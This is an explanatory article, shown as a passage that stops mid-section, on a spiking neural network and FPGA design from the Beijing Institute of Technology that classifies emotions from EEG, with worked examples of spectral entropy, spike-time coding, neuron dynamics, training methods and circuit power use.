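# The neuromorphic system that classifies emotions from EEG in 18 microseconds

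## What did the researchers report?

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers train computer programs to sort these recordings into emotion categories such as positive, neutral and negative. In November 2026, a group at the Beijing Institute of Technology reported a system that makes each classification in 18 microseconds (millionths of a second), using 2.66 microjoules of energy. The system combines a neural network that computes with brief pulses, called the Dynamic Adaptive Spiking Neural Network (DA-SNN), and a hardware design for running that network with little wasted work.

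The group published the work in *National Science Review*, an Oxford University Press journal. The figures here come from a Neuroscience News article of 3 November, *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain's Emotion Waves* (2026), which credits the institute and the journal as its source. The article compares the new system with EEGNet, a small network that EEG researchers often use as a baseline. The new system used 97.5% less energy per inference (one run of a trained network on one stretch of EEG). Latency, the time from the start of that run to its result, fell from milliseconds to 18 microseconds. This excludes the time needed to record the EEG, which is far longer.

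The researchers reported an accuracy of up to 96.85% on SEED, a widely used collection of EEG recordings. They also tested the system on four other collections (SEED-IV, SEED-V, DEAP and DREAMER) and, according to Neuroscience News, found it markedly more robust to random noise, slow drift in the signal and interference from muscles. The significance of the 96.85% depends on how the system was tested, above all on whether the people in the test had also supplied training data.

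### A design on a reprogrammable chip

The team ran its design on a Xilinx Zynq-7020, a mass-produced field-programmable gate array (FPGA) that any laboratory can buy, at a clock speed of 100 megahertz. The word "chip" in the news headline needs correcting, because only the design is new.

An FPGA starts as a grid of generic parts. Most are lookup tables, tiny memories that store the right output for every combination of a few input bits. The grid also has larger memories, multiplication blocks, and wires with programmable switches. Engineers describe the circuit they want in a specialised language, and software turns the description into a configuration file. Loading the file fills the tables and sets the switches so that the FPGA behaves as that circuit, and loading a different file produces a different circuit. Different parts of the circuit work at the same time, whereas a processor core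 steps through instructions. The Zynq-7020 is a modest member of its family, with about 53,000 lookup tables and 220 multiplication blocks, and it has two ordinary processor cores on the same chip. At 100 megahertz, each clock tick lasts 10 nanoseconds, so 18 microseconds is about 1,800 ticks.

An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is manufactured to one design and can't be rewired later. It is smaller and faster than an FPGA doing the same job and uses less energy, because it has no switchable wiring to drive and no unused blocks leaking current. But the first batch is expensive and takes months to prepare, and a mistake may mean starting again, so hardware groups usually prototype on an FPGA and have an ASIC made later, if at all.

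The energy figure of 2.66 microjoules applies to the Zynq-7020. An ASIC version would probably use less, but how much less depends on the manufacturing process, the memory and the supply voltage, and researchers would have to measure a manufactured chip to find out.

This kind of prototyping is common in the field. *A Robust, Open-Source Framework for Spiking Neural Networks on Low-End FPGAs* (2025) explains that engineers choose FPGAs for pulse-based networks because the hardware can do many things in parallel and can be reconfigured for each new network. It also shows that the designs differ widely in size. One earlier accelerator, Firefly, used hundreds of multiplication blocks and tens of thousands of lookup tables on a much larger Xilinx device. The emotion classifier fits on a Zynq-7020, which suggests that its network is fairly small.

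In late October 2026, *Neural chip decodes interactions between brain regions* (Luterbacher, 2026) described LogSync, which is a chip in a fuller sense than the Beijing design. This custom chip from the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne (EPFL) measures about 4 by 2 millimetres. It tracks communication between brain regions and identifies cognitive and emotional states in real time. It is intended for deep brain stimulation, a treatment in which an implant sends electrical pulses to chosen parts of the brain. Doctors already use the treatment widely for Parkinson's disease, and researchers are exploring it for severe psychiatric disorders. The two systems have little in common beyond the word "chip" and the mention of emotion, since LogSync is an implant for patients who undergo surgery, while the Beijing design works on signals from outside the skull.

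### What EEG records

The current from a single nerve cell is far too weak to detect through bone and skin. When very large numbers of neighbouring cells in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, receive input at nearly the same time, their currents add up and produce a voltage of some tens of microvolts at the scalp. EEG tracks changes in that voltage within milliseconds, but it is much worse at showing where they come from, because the skull blurs the signal and each electrode picks up a mixture from a wide area. Muscles in the face and scalp also produce voltages, which are often larger.

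The trace from one electrode looks like an irregular wave, but mathematically it is a sum of regular waves of different frequencies. Researchers measure how much of the signal falls into each of five standard frequency bands, whose limits vary slightly between laboratories. The table uses the theta to gamma ranges from *Local Spike Timing Enables Gradient-based Learning in Neural Microcircuits* (2026) and the conventional range for delta.

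| Band | Frequency (cycles per second) | When it is typically prominent |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | about 1–4 | Deep sleep |
| Theta | 4–8 | Drowsiness, some memory tasks |
| Alpha | 8–14 | Relaxed wakefulness, especially with eyes closed |
| Beta | 14–31 | Alertness and active concentration |
| Gamma | 31–40 (many laboratories go higher) | Some perceptual and attention tasks |

The right-hand column lists loose tendencies, none of which is an emotion. No band has a known level that indicates "sad" or "happy". An emotion classifier has to find a pattern across many electrodes and several bands at once, so researchers use a neural network instead of writing a rule.

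People can mask what their faces and voices show, and *Spiking neural networks for EEG signal analysis using wavelet transform* cites this as a reason for using brain signals to classify emotions. The argument is reasonable, although EEG may still be difficult to interpret even if it is hard to fake.

### What an emotion classifier takes in and puts out

The *Local Spike Timing* study illustrates the task with a different network from the Beijing team's. Its researchers used recordings from SEED and DEAP and split each person's data into 60% for training, 20% for validation (checking progress and choosing settings) and 20% for the final test. They cut the recordings into three-second clips and kept 14 electrodes. For each electrode, they calculated how evenly the signal's power was spread across the frequencies within each of four bands, from theta to gamma, and tracked that quantity through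 the clip. They then converted the results into pulses, so the classifier received 56 streams of pulses per clip (one for each electrode and band).

For SEED, the network chose one of three categories. For DEAP, it made two separate either-or decisions, one on valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and one on arousal (how activated the person is). A tense moment in a thriller and a dull afternoon might both score low on valence but differ widely on arousal. Accuracy figures for the two datasets have different baselines, because random guessing is right about a third of the time with three equally common categories and about half the time with two.

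The Beijing system follows the same general steps. It computes spectral entropy, a similar measure of spread, in short time windows, arranges the values on a grid by electrode position, and turns them into pulses for the network to classify.

### Ordinary and spiking networks

An artificial neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers in it. Its basic unit, loosely modelled on a nerve cell, takes several input numbers *x*, multiplies each by a weight *w*, adds the products and a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

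*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

The output *y* becomes an input for units in the next layer. Training runs many labeled examples through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce its errors. After training, the weights stay fixed, and inference means computing the output for new inputs. EEGNet is a convolutional network, which slides the same small set of weights along the recording to detect a particular local pattern wherever it occurs.

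Nearly all the computation in such a network is multiplication and addition, and a conventional design performs every multiplication for every input. According to Neuroscience News, this is the main source of waste in standard EEG classifiers, because they do the full calculation even on stretches of signal with almost no information about emotion.

A spiking neural network (SNN) has units of another kind. As Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware implementation of FPGA-based spiking attention neural network accelerator*, explain, the units communicate through discrete, all-or-nothing events, called spikes, where ordinary units pass on continuous values. Each unit keeps an internal quantity, its membrane potential, named after the voltage across the wall of a living nerve cell. In the commonest textbook version, the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, the potential *V* changes at each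 time step *t* like this:

*V*(*t*) = *λV*(*t* − 1) + *w*₁*s*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*s*₂(*t*) + …

Each *s* is 1 if a spike arrives on that input at that moment and 0 otherwise. The factor *λ*, a little below 1, makes the potential leak away over time. When *V* reaches a threshold, the unit sends out a spike and its potential drops back.

Whether the unit fires depends on how close together spikes arrive. Suppose the threshold is 1, the leak factor is 0.9 per step and each incoming spike has a weight of 0.6. The first spike raises the potential to 0.6, which is below the threshold. If a second arrives two steps later, the potential has leaked to 0.486, the new spike raises it to 1.086, and the unit fires. If the second arrives nine steps after the first, the potential has leaked to about 0.23, the new spike raises it to only 0.83, and the unit doesn't fire. An ordinary unit has no memory of recent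 inputs unless its designer adds one.

DA-SNN could save energy because its signals are zeros and ones. Multiplying a weight by 1 just means adding the weight, which takes a much simpler circuit than a full multiplication, and the hardware can skip multiplications by 0. The fewer spikes the network produces, the more work the hardware can skip. Each neuron fires at most once per inference, and the team measured an average firing rate of about 35%, so roughly two-thirds of the neurons never fire in a typical run. Neuroscience News reports that this halves the theoretical amount of computation compared with a conventional dense network.

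Halving the number of operations does not account for a reduction to one-fortieth. The rest of the difference must come from something else, possibly the hardware, the size of the networks or the way each system represents numbers.

### What "neuromorphic" covers

"Neuromorphic" describes hardware or software that borrows the brain's way of computing, usually by using spikes and by doing work only when input arrives. The term covers chips whose analogue circuits physically imitate the voltages of nerve cells, digital chips designed around spikes, and, for some writers, any program that simulates a spiking network on an ordinary computer. The Beijing system is a digital design, though its circuits exist as a configuration of an FPGA.

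In *Theoretical advances and practical applications of spiking neural networks, volume II*, an editorial for a collection of research papers, Di Caterina, Zhang and Liu (2026) name biological plausibility and energy efficiency as the key strengths of spiking networks. They write that these networks can run on significantly less power than conventional ones, but the saving depends on the hardware. The experiments in *Local Spike Timing Enables Gradient-based Learning in Neural Microcircuits* ran on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a powerful graphics card made for dense arithmetic. The card is a sensible choice for research on learning, but it gains little from a missing spike because it generally carries out the multiplication by zero anyway. A sparse network saves energy only on hardware that skips these multiplications, so the Beijing group designed its network and hardware together. In its accelerator,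 the processing elements of the spiking network become active only when a spike reaches them.

### Why the team wanted low power

A brain-computer interface reads brain signals and passes them to a computer, for example to move a cursor. An *affective* brain-computer interface does this with signals that relate to emotion. According to Neuroscience News, supporters of affective interfaces envision using them for continuous mental health monitoring, psychiatric diagnosis, assistive technology, and workplaces or machines that adapt to a person's mental state. Several of these uses would require a device with a small battery that someone can wear all day.

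Other engineers have given similar reasons. *Hardware Acceleration of EEG-based Emotion Classification Systems*, a survey, suggests that a wearable classifier might track the emotions of patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (a disease that gradually paralyses the body), autism or Alzheimer's disease in real time, in the hope of easing their social integration and improving their care. The case is easy to understand for someone who can no longer move their face or speak, but it is weaker for a consumer headset, because the wearer can usually say how they feel.

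Neuroscience News reports that power consumption is the bottleneck that has kept emotion classifiers out of everyday wearables, since conventional networks drain a portable battery within hours. Low power is necessary for all-day use, but it may not be the only obstacle. *The Promise of Spiking Neural Networks for Ubiquitous Computing* (2025), a survey of spiking networks for everyday devices, lists ecological validity as a requirement alongside computational efficiency, meaning that the classifier has to work in ordinary life and not only in experiments. Faster and more efficient circuits don't help meet that second requirement.

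### Earlier work at the institute

Spiking networks for EEG were an established line of research by the time of the announcement. *Spiking neural networks for EEG signal analysis*, a 2025 survey by Cai, Lin and colleagues, describes a move in emotion recognition from general-purpose, biologically inspired models, such as NeuCube, to networks designed around the structure of EEG. One of these, EESCN, combined an entropy measure for each frequency band with a spike encoder and a convolutional spiking classifier, so the general approach of using entropy features, spikes and a classifier together predates DA-SNN.

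*ELAI-SGCN* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the Beijing Institute of Technology's own model of this kind. It appeared in the journal *Neural Networks* in May, half a year before the DA-SNN announcement. A trainable encoder first turns raw EEG into sparse spikes. A graph convolution then treats brain regions as points in a network and learns how strongly to connect them, so that a reading from one region can inform the interpretation of another. The model reached 94.63% accuracy on SEED with three categories, and 87.08% for valence and 89.96% for arousal on DEAP.

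ELAI-SGCN is also small, with about 60,000 adjustable numbers, and needs about 360,000 arithmetic operations. Liu and colleagues compared it on SEED with an established non-spiking model, the Dynamic Graph Convolutional Neural Network, and reported 99.8% fewer adjustable numbers and a more than 250-fold reduction in operations. These counts are useful for comparing model designs, but they leave out the time and energy needed to move data in and out of memory, which can exceed those needed for the arithmetic. The DA-SNN researchers reported time and energy on a physical device, in microseconds and microjoules. DA-SNN's best SEED score is about two percentage points higher than ELAI-SGCN's, but a gap that small doesn't mean much unless both teams split the data in the same way.

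The hardware also has a precedent. In *基于异步芯片的多模态神经生理信号采集技术* (roughly, "acquiring several kinds of neurophysiological signal with an asynchronous chip"), Zhu, Tian and colleagues (July 2022) described a chip for processing signals from the body. Unlike most digital chips, an asynchronous chip has no common clock, and its parts act when data reach them. The researchers, from the Beijing institute and Lanzhou University, argued that the body's signals don't follow a common clock either, so synchronous recording captures them imprecisely and inefficiently. They called their chip the first asynchronous one for physiological signals and listed low power and precise timing among its strengths.

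Three of those researchers, Lixian Zhu, Fuze Tian and Bin Hu, also helped develop ELAI-SGCN. The DA-SNN system combines the two themes of their earlier papers, a spiking model of EEG and hardware that does not rely on a single clock. It plausibly developed directly from that work, but a shared institute and approach alone do not establish that the same people built it.

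## How does the system turn brain waves into an emotion label?

The software first reduces each short window of the EEG recording to features, which are numbers that summarise some property of the signal. It weakens the features that seem to be noise or repetition, then converts the features into spikes for the spiking network at the system's centre. The network never receives the raw voltages, although Neuroscience News describes the system as decoding emotion from raw EEG.

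Calculating features first is an established approach. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *EEG-Based Emotion Classification Using Spiking Neural Networks*, extracted features with three standard mathematical tools, passed them to a spiking network, and tested the method on DEAP and SEED. ELAI-SGCN, the Beijing institute's earlier model, took in raw EEG instead. Choosing features in advance allows a smaller network because part of the analysis is already done, but the network can't recover anything the features leave out.

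### Measuring how power spreads across frequencies

The Beijing system's feature is spectral entropy. To calculate it, software takes a window of the recording from one electrode and applies a Fourier transform, a standard procedure for finding how strongly each frequency contributes to a signal. Squaring the strength of each contribution gives its power. Dividing each power by the total gives a set of shares, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, that add up to 1. The entropy is then:

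*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ log *p*ₙ) / log *N*

Here *N* is the number of shares. Dividing by log *N* keeps *H* between 0 and 1 regardless of *N*. *H* is 0 when all the power is at one frequency and 1 when every frequency has the same share.

Suppose a window has powers of 14, 2, 2 and 2 square microvolts in four frequency bands, so their shares of the total power are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the large share contributes about 0.250 to the entropy sum and each small one about 0.230, which makes 0.940. Dividing by log 4, or 1.386, gives an entropy of about 0.68. Four equal powers would give exactly 1, and shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 would give about 0.12.

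Entropy has an advantage over plain power because it doesn't change with the overall size of the EEG signal, which depends partly on things unrelated to emotion, such as the thickness of the skull and how well the electrode touches the skin. Doubling every voltage in the window quadruples all the powers but leaves the shares, and therefore the entropy, unchanged.

The calculation also leaves out which frequency is strongest, so a window dominated by alpha waves and one dominated by beta waves can both have an entropy of 0.68. Researchers can distinguish the two by calculating a separate entropy for each band from the finer frequencies within it. The Beijing system appears to do this, since Neuroscience News reports that its features represent changes across frequency bands, brain regions and time. Even so, entropy doesn't record whether the waves at two electrodes rise and fall together,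 which some other EEG methods use as a sign that two regions are interacting.

The length of the window also matters. A one-second window can separate frequencies that are one cycle per second apart, so the theta band, from 4 to 8 cycles per second, provides only four or five power values. An entropy calculated from so few values varies a good deal by chance. A two-second window provides about twice as many values but blends everything that happened during those two seconds.

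### Arranging the values by electrode position

The software then arranges the entropy values on a two-dimensional grid according to the electrodes' positions. The top row might hold values from the forehead and the bottom row values from the back of the head. Each combination of band and time slice gets its own grid, so the input resembles a stack of small, coarse images. With 62 electrodes, five bands and ten time slices, for example, the stack would contain 3,100 values.

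*GLSTNet*, another model for classifying emotions from EEG, uses an 8-by-9 grid of this kind for both DEAP, which has 32 electrodes, and SEED, which has 62. The grid has 72 cells, so 40 are empty for DEAP and 10 for SEED.

The grid preserves which electrodes are neighbours. In a list that goes row by row, the rightmost electrode in one row comes just before the leftmost electrode in the next. The electrode directly behind the rightmost one might be nine places further down the list. A network can learn the true arrangement from a list, but it needs more training data and more weights. On a grid, a convolutional network can directly detect local patterns, such as high entropy across several neighbouring electrodes.

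A flat grid only approximates a curved head, and it suits local patterns better than relationships between distant regions. ELAI-SGCN instead used a graph, in which training could strengthen a direct link between any two regions. But a grid is simpler to build into a circuit, because every cell's neighbours are in the same relative positions, so the circuit can find them without looking up a table of connections.

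### Weakening uninformative features

Many values on the grid are of little use. Some reflect noise, and others largely repeat each other because neighbouring electrodes pick up overlapping mixtures of the same brain activity. According to Neuroscience News, a gating module filters out background noise and suppresses redundant features before the system creates any spikes.

A gate in a neural network usually multiplies each feature by a number between 0 and 1. A common formula for that number is:

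*g* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

*z* is a weighted sum of the features, with weights set by training. A large positive *z* gives *g* close to 1, which lets the feature through almost unchanged, and a large negative *z* gives *g* close to 0. Suppose two electrodes both have an entropy of 0.68, but *z* is 2 for one and −3 for the other. Their gates are about 0.88 and 0.05, which reduce the entropy values to about 0.60 and 0.03. The DA-SNN gate may use a different formula, but any gate of this general type has the same effect.

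Because *z* depends on the features themselves, an electrode's signal can pass in one window and be weakened in the next. Permanently removing the least useful electrodes would take less computation, but the system couldn't adjust if an electrode worked well for most of a session and then came loose.

The gate can save energy because it acts before features are turned into spikes. A feature it suppresses produces a late spike or none, so the network does little or no work on it afterwards. The gate itself takes some computation, so it saves energy overall only if it removes more work than it adds.

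A signal counts as "uninformative" only if it didn't help predict the labels in the training data. The gate could therefore keep muscle activity if people tended to smile during the cheerful films.

### Turning values into spike times

The spiking network now needs the remaining values converted into spikes, whereas an ordinary network would multiply them by its weights directly. The Beijing team uses single-spike temporal encoding, in which each value produces one spike and larger values spike earlier. Many researchers call this time-to-first-spike coding.

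A simple linear rule illustrates the idea. For a feature *x* between 0 and 1 and a period of *T* time steps, the spike could occur at:

*t* = *T*(1 − *x*)

With ten steps, the 0.60 from the gating example produces a spike at step 4. The 0.03 would produce one at 9.7, which rounds to step 10, the end of the period. A designer might drop spikes that late so that a heavily suppressed feature produces no spike.

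An early spike indicates a large feature value, not a strong emotion. For spectral entropy, a large value means that power is spread evenly across frequencies. Whether that makes "positive" or "negative" more likely depends on the electrode, the frequency band and the weights the network has learned.

The rule requires features between 0 and 1. Software would normally scale a feature by subtracting its smallest possible value, then dividing by the difference between its largest and smallest possible values. A small circuit can add two numbers in a single clock tick, but division often takes many ticks or a lot of circuitry, especially with floating-point numbers (a computer's version of scientific notation, which stores the digits and exponent separately). Neuroscience News reports that the Beijing encoding turns stronger features into earlier spikes without floating-point division.

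Engineers can do this in several ways. They can calculate the divisor once, after training, and store its reciprocal, so that the circuit only has to multiply. They can choose a range that is a power of two, because dividing a binary number by 8 just moves its digits three places to the right. Or they can avoid calculating the spike time by using a threshold that starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 at every step. Each feature spikes as soon as the threshold reaches or falls below its value. The value of 0.60 spikes at step 4 and the value of 0.03 at step 10, as the linear rule requires, but the circuit only subtracts and compares. The description in Neuroscience News fits all three methods, so it doesn't show which formula the team chose.

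Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the same code for similar reasons in smart glasses that recognise emotion from images of the eyes. They argue that it suits the limited hardware in eyewear because each neuron sends at most one spike, which makes the network's activity extremely sparse.

### How a neuron decides when to fire

The leaky neuron described earlier, whose potential fades between spikes, is an awkward match for this code. An early spike stands for a large value, but in a leaky neuron it has more time to fade and so has less influence by the end than a late spike with the same weight. Designers of single-spike networks often solve this problem by letting each incoming spike start a steady push that continues until the end of the period:

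*V*(*t*) = *w*₁(*t* − *t*₁) + *w*₂(*t* − *t*₂) + …

The sum includes only inputs that have already spiked, where *t*₁ is the time of the spike on input 1, and so on. An early spike affects the potential *V* for longer, so it counts for more. The neuron fires when *V* reaches a threshold *θ*. DA-SNN may use a different equation, but this one is common and easy to work through by hand.

For example, a neuron might have a threshold of 2.2 and three inputs. Input A has a value of 0.9, so it spikes at step 1, and its weight is 0.3. Input B has a value of 0.6, spikes at step 4 and has a weight of 0.2. Input C has a value of 0.4, spikes at step 6 and has a weight of −0.3, which lowers the potential.

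| Step | From A | From B | From C | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 2.3 (fires) |

Without input C, the potential would have reached 2.4 at step 7 and the neuron would have fired one step earlier. If A's value had been 0.5 instead of 0.9, its spike would have arrived at step 5, the potential would have reached only 1.5 by step 10, and the neuron would not have fired. The output depends on each input's size and weight, as in an ordinary network, but here the output is the time at which the neuron fires.

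The calculation needs no multiplication. The circuit keeps a running total of the weights of all inputs that have spiked and adds this total to the potential at each step. In the example, the total is 0.3 after A's spike, 0.5 after B's and 0.2 after C's.

Once the neuron fires, the network switches it off until the next window, so each neuron fires at most once per inference. A second spike would add nothing, because the time of the first already encodes the neuron's full output. That spike goes to the next layer, where it acts as an input like A, B and C.

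### Adapting the window and reading the answer

Designers have to decide how long each neuron should add up its inputs. This period is called the integration window, and it is separate from the window of EEG being classified. If the integration window is fixed at ten steps and each layer waits for the previous one to finish, a four-layer network takes 40 steps to give an answer, and many of those steps may contain no spikes. If the window is too short, it cuts off spikes that the neuron needed.

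Neuroscience News reports that DA-SNN adjusts its integration windows to match the incoming spikes, which concentrates its computation where there is the most information. Suppose a layer receives spikes at steps 3, 4, 4, 5 and 9. A window that opens at step 3 and closes at step 5 catches four of the five spikes in three steps instead of ten. Stopping early is relatively safe because time-to-first-spike coding sends the largest values first, so the missed spike at step 9 represents the smallest value.

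The network might adjust each window by opening it at the first spike and closing it once spikes become rare, or it might use a small formula, learned in training, that sets the start and length from the input. Either way, the window affects the answer as well as the amount of computation. For example, the neuron in the table fires if its window lasts until step 8, but not if the window closes at step 7. A network therefore has to use the same windowing rule in training and in use, because its learned weights fit only that rule.

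The final layer usually has one neuron for each category, so a three-category test on SEED would need three. In single-spike networks, the first of these neurons to fire commonly determines the label. If the "positive" neuron fires at step 6, before the "neutral" and "negative" neurons, the label is "positive" and the network can stop there. Some designs instead compare the output neurons' final potentials, which gives an answer even when none of them fires. The Neuroscience News account of DA-SNN is compatible with both approaches.

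A network with three output neurons can produce only three labels, in this case positive, neutral and negative. Unless its designers add a way to reject an input, it will assign one of these labels even to a recording from a sleeping person or from an electrode cap that no one is wearing.

### How training works without a usable slope

Engineers normally decide how to adjust the weights during training by calculating a gradient, which shows how much the error would change if each weight rose slightly. This calculation requires the output to vary smoothly with the weights.

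That relationship doesn't hold for a neuron that spikes. At step 7, the neuron in the table has a potential of 2.1 and a threshold of 2.2. Raising one of its weights slightly might lift the potential to 2.11, but the neuron still wouldn't fire, so its output would stay at 0. The slope of the output is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where the output jumps and has no slope. An ordinary gradient would therefore be zero almost everywhere, and the weights would never change.

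One common solution is a surrogate gradient. The network still uses all-or-nothing spikes to calculate its answer, but when the training program works backwards to adjust the weights, it replaces the jump with an invented slope that is steepest near the threshold. A simple version sets the slope to 1 − |*V* − *θ*| for potentials within 1 of the threshold, and to 0 elsewhere. At a potential of 2.1 the slope is 0.9, so the weights can change. At 0.4 the slope is 0, and the weights stay the same because a small change wouldn't affect the output. The surrogate is mathematically wrong, but it works well in practice because it usually moves the weights in a useful direction.

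Researchers can also avoid the problem by treating the time of the spike as the output, because that time does change smoothly. For the type of neuron in the table, setting the potential equal to the threshold and solving for time gives:

*t* = (*θ* + *w*₁*t*₁ + *w*₂*t*₂ + *w*₃*t*₃) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃)

With the example's numbers, the numerator is 2.2 + 0.3 + 0.8 − 1.8 = 1.5 and the denominator is 0.2, so the exact firing time is 7.5. A circuit that checks only at whole steps registers the spike at step 8. The slope of the firing time with respect to a weight *w*ᵢ is (*t*ᵢ − *t*) divided by the sum of the weights, which for input A is (1 − 7.5) / 0.2 = −32.5. Raising A's weight from 0.30 to 0.31 should make the spike about a third of a step earlier. Solving the equation again gives 7.19, close to the prediction.

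Gradients of spike times are exact, but a neuron that never fires has no spike time and therefore no gradient. Training can't make it fire without an additional rule. The gradient can also become extremely large when the weights nearly cancel out, as in the example, where they add up to 0.2. Surrogate gradients work better for silent neurons, as long as the potential comes near the threshold. Engineers can also train an ordinary network and convert its weights for a spiking one.

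Any of these methods could produce a network that fits the published description of DA-SNN, so it is unclear from the description which one the team used. The choice does not directly affect the energy used per classification, because the network is normally trained beforehand on ordinary computers and the device only stores the finished weights. It could affect accuracy and how many neurons fire, since designers can penalize spikes during training.

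### One spike or many

The main alternative to single-spike encoding is rate coding, in which the number of spikes represents the value. Over ten steps, a value of 0.7 becomes seven spikes. *Hybrid Spike-Encoded Spiking Neural Networks for Real-Time EEG Seizure Detection* discusses both rate coding and change-based encoding, which creates a spike when the signal changes by a set amount. Change-based encoding suits a continuous trace such as raw EEG. It is less well suited to the Beijing system, because that system's encoder receives features already extracted from the signal.

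Rate coding needs many time steps and spikes to represent a value precisely. Many rate-coded systems generate spikes at random, with a probability at each step equal to the value. For a value of 0.7, the typical error in the observed rate is about 0.05 after 100 steps and about 0.014 after 1,000. By then the neuron has sent around 700 spikes, each requiring computation in the next layer. *A Resource-efficient Spiking Neural Network Accelerator Supporting Emerging Neural Encoding* (2022) reports that large spiking networks in earlier research needed spike trains of up to 1,000 steps to approach the accuracy of ordinary networks, which offset their efficiency. The paper's FPGA accelerator supports newer codes with shorter trains. It cut latency by 90% and power by 25% compared with previous work, although part of the gain came from more parallel circuits and fewer memory accesses.

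Single-spike encoding replaces those 700 spikes with one. It still needs enough time steps to tell different values apart, because ten steps allow only about ten levels. More steps give finer values but a slower answer, so a designer has to compromise.

Using fewer spikes makes the encoding more sensitive to errors. Losing one spike out of 700 changes a rate-coded neuron's value by about 0.001, while a single-spike neuron that loses its only spike loses the whole value. Moving a spike by one time step changes a single-spike value by 0.1 when there are ten steps, but has no effect on a rate-coded value.

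Errors can also grow as they pass through the network. In the three-input neuron above, delaying input A's spike by one step, from step 1 to step 2, delays the exact firing time by one and a half steps, from 7.5 to 9.0. If the integration window closes at step 8, this delay prevents the neuron from firing.

On an FPGA, these timing errors come mainly from the EEG rather than the circuit. Digital hardware counts its time steps exactly, whereas analogue neuromorphic circuits can have small random variations in timing. Noise in the recording changes the entropy values, which changes the spike times. The robustness to noise that the Beijing team reports would therefore be notable for a single-spike network. The gate and the smoothing from calculating entropy over a whole window might both contribute to it.

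### What a firing rate of 35% means

In a dense layer, every neuron sends a value to every neuron it connects to. If only 35% of neurons fire, computation should fall by 65%, but the reported reduction is 50%. The neurons with more connections may fire more often. Suppose an early layer has 1,000 neurons with 100 outgoing connections each, and half of them fire. A later layer has 1,000 neurons with 10 connections each, and a fifth of them fire. The average firing rate is 35%, but the network carries out 52,000 of a possible 110,000 operations, or 47%. The team may also have counted work that doesn't depend on spikes, such as updating potentials and comparing them with thresholds.

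DA-SNN's 35% firing rate is hard to compare with rates in other studies because it covers a complete run. When neurons can fire repeatedly, researchers usually count spikes per neuron per time step. *UDC-SNN*, a spiking system that classifies emotions from EEG and heart recordings, reports rates of 0.47 and 0.48 for its EEG model on two emotional dimensions, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for its heart model. If those are rates per time step, an EEG neuron fires nearly twice on average over four steps. If a DA-SNN run lasted ten steps, its rate per step would be 3.5%.

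Even so, 35% is not an especially low share of neurons. *Spiking neurons-based facial emotion recognition* reports a sparsity of 99.52% for a spiking classifier of facial expressions, meaning that less than half a percent of the possible activity occurred. That classifier works on images, where large areas of background contain nothing useful. EEG features contain less that can be ignored, because every electrode always picks up some brain activity.

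### Which parts make the difference

Researchers measure what each part of a system contributes by running ablations, tests in which they remove or replace one part and leave the rest unchanged. The 96.85% accuracy and 35% firing rate are results for the complete DA-SNN system, so they don't measure the contribution of any single step.

Ablations could show what each part of the system contributes. Removing the gate would show whether it improves accuracy, reduces the number of spikes, or both. Fixing the integration windows at one length would show how much the adaptive version saves. If the network performed just as well after being retrained with the electrodes shuffled on the grid, it would not be using the layout of the scalp. The parts may also depend on each other. For instance, adaptive windows might save very little without the gate to remove weak features, because late spikes would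 keep the windows open.

The most revealing test might be to compare the spiking network with a much simpler program, a linear classifier, using the same entropy values. A linear classifier adds up weighted features and picks the category with the highest total. If it came within one or two percentage points of the spiking network's 96.85% accuracy, most of that accuracy would come from the entropy features, and the spiking network's main benefit would be its low energy use.

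## How does the hardware avoid wasted work?

A circuit that skips work when there are no spikes can still waste energy because its clock usually keeps running. The Beijing team used processing elements that wait for spikes and also divided its accelerator into two parts with separate clocks.

### Where a digital circuit uses energy

A digital circuit represents each 0 or 1 as a low or high voltage on a wire. Raising the voltage fills the wire and the transistors attached to it with charge, and lowering it drains the charge away. Both steps produce heat. The power used for switching is:

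*P* = *α* × *C* × *V*² × *f*

*C* is the capacitance (how much charge the wires hold per volt), *V* is the supply voltage and *f* is the clock frequency. *α* is the activity, the fraction of clock ticks on which a typical wire charges.

The clock signal can take a large share of this power. It has to reach every flip-flop, a one-bit memory that updates on each clock tick, at almost the same moment, so engineers build a branching network of wires and amplifiers to carry it. This network charges on every tick, giving it an activity of 1, while data wires change much less often. For example, a block might have 100 picofarads of data wiring with an activity of 0.1, and 30 picofarads of clock wiring. At 1 volt and 100 megahertz, the data wiring uses 1 milliwatt and the clock wiring uses 3 milliwatts. If data stop arriving, the block still uses those 3 milliwatts until something stops the clock.

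Transistors also leak a little current when switched off. Leakage continues as long as the circuit has power, regardless of activity or clock frequency.

Sparse spikes reduce *α* on the data wires, and stopping the clock in an idle block reduces it on the clock wires. Giving each block its own clock can also reduce *C*, because no single clock network has to synchronize the whole circuit. Separate clocks also let engineers choose a lower *f* for blocks with less work. But halving *f* doubles the time a task takes, so the switching energy per task stays the same and the leakage energy doubles.

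*V* has the largest effect on switching power because it is squared, so lowering it from 1 volt to 0.8 would save 36%. Spikes and separate clocks don't reduce *V*. On a custom chip, a slow block can often run at a lower voltage than its neighbours, but all the programmable logic on the Zynq-7020 shares one supply.

### Additions and memory reads

Spikes let the hardware add weights instead of multiplying them. This saves energy because the usual way to multiply two 8-bit numbers is to add as many as eight shifted copies of one of them. Some spiking designs still multiply, however. The design in *An FPGA-Based Spiking Neural Network for Spatiotemporal Pattern Learning and Classification* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses 712 multiplication blocks, more than three times as many as the Zynq-7020 has, partly because it smooths the spikes into continuous values before applying the weights.

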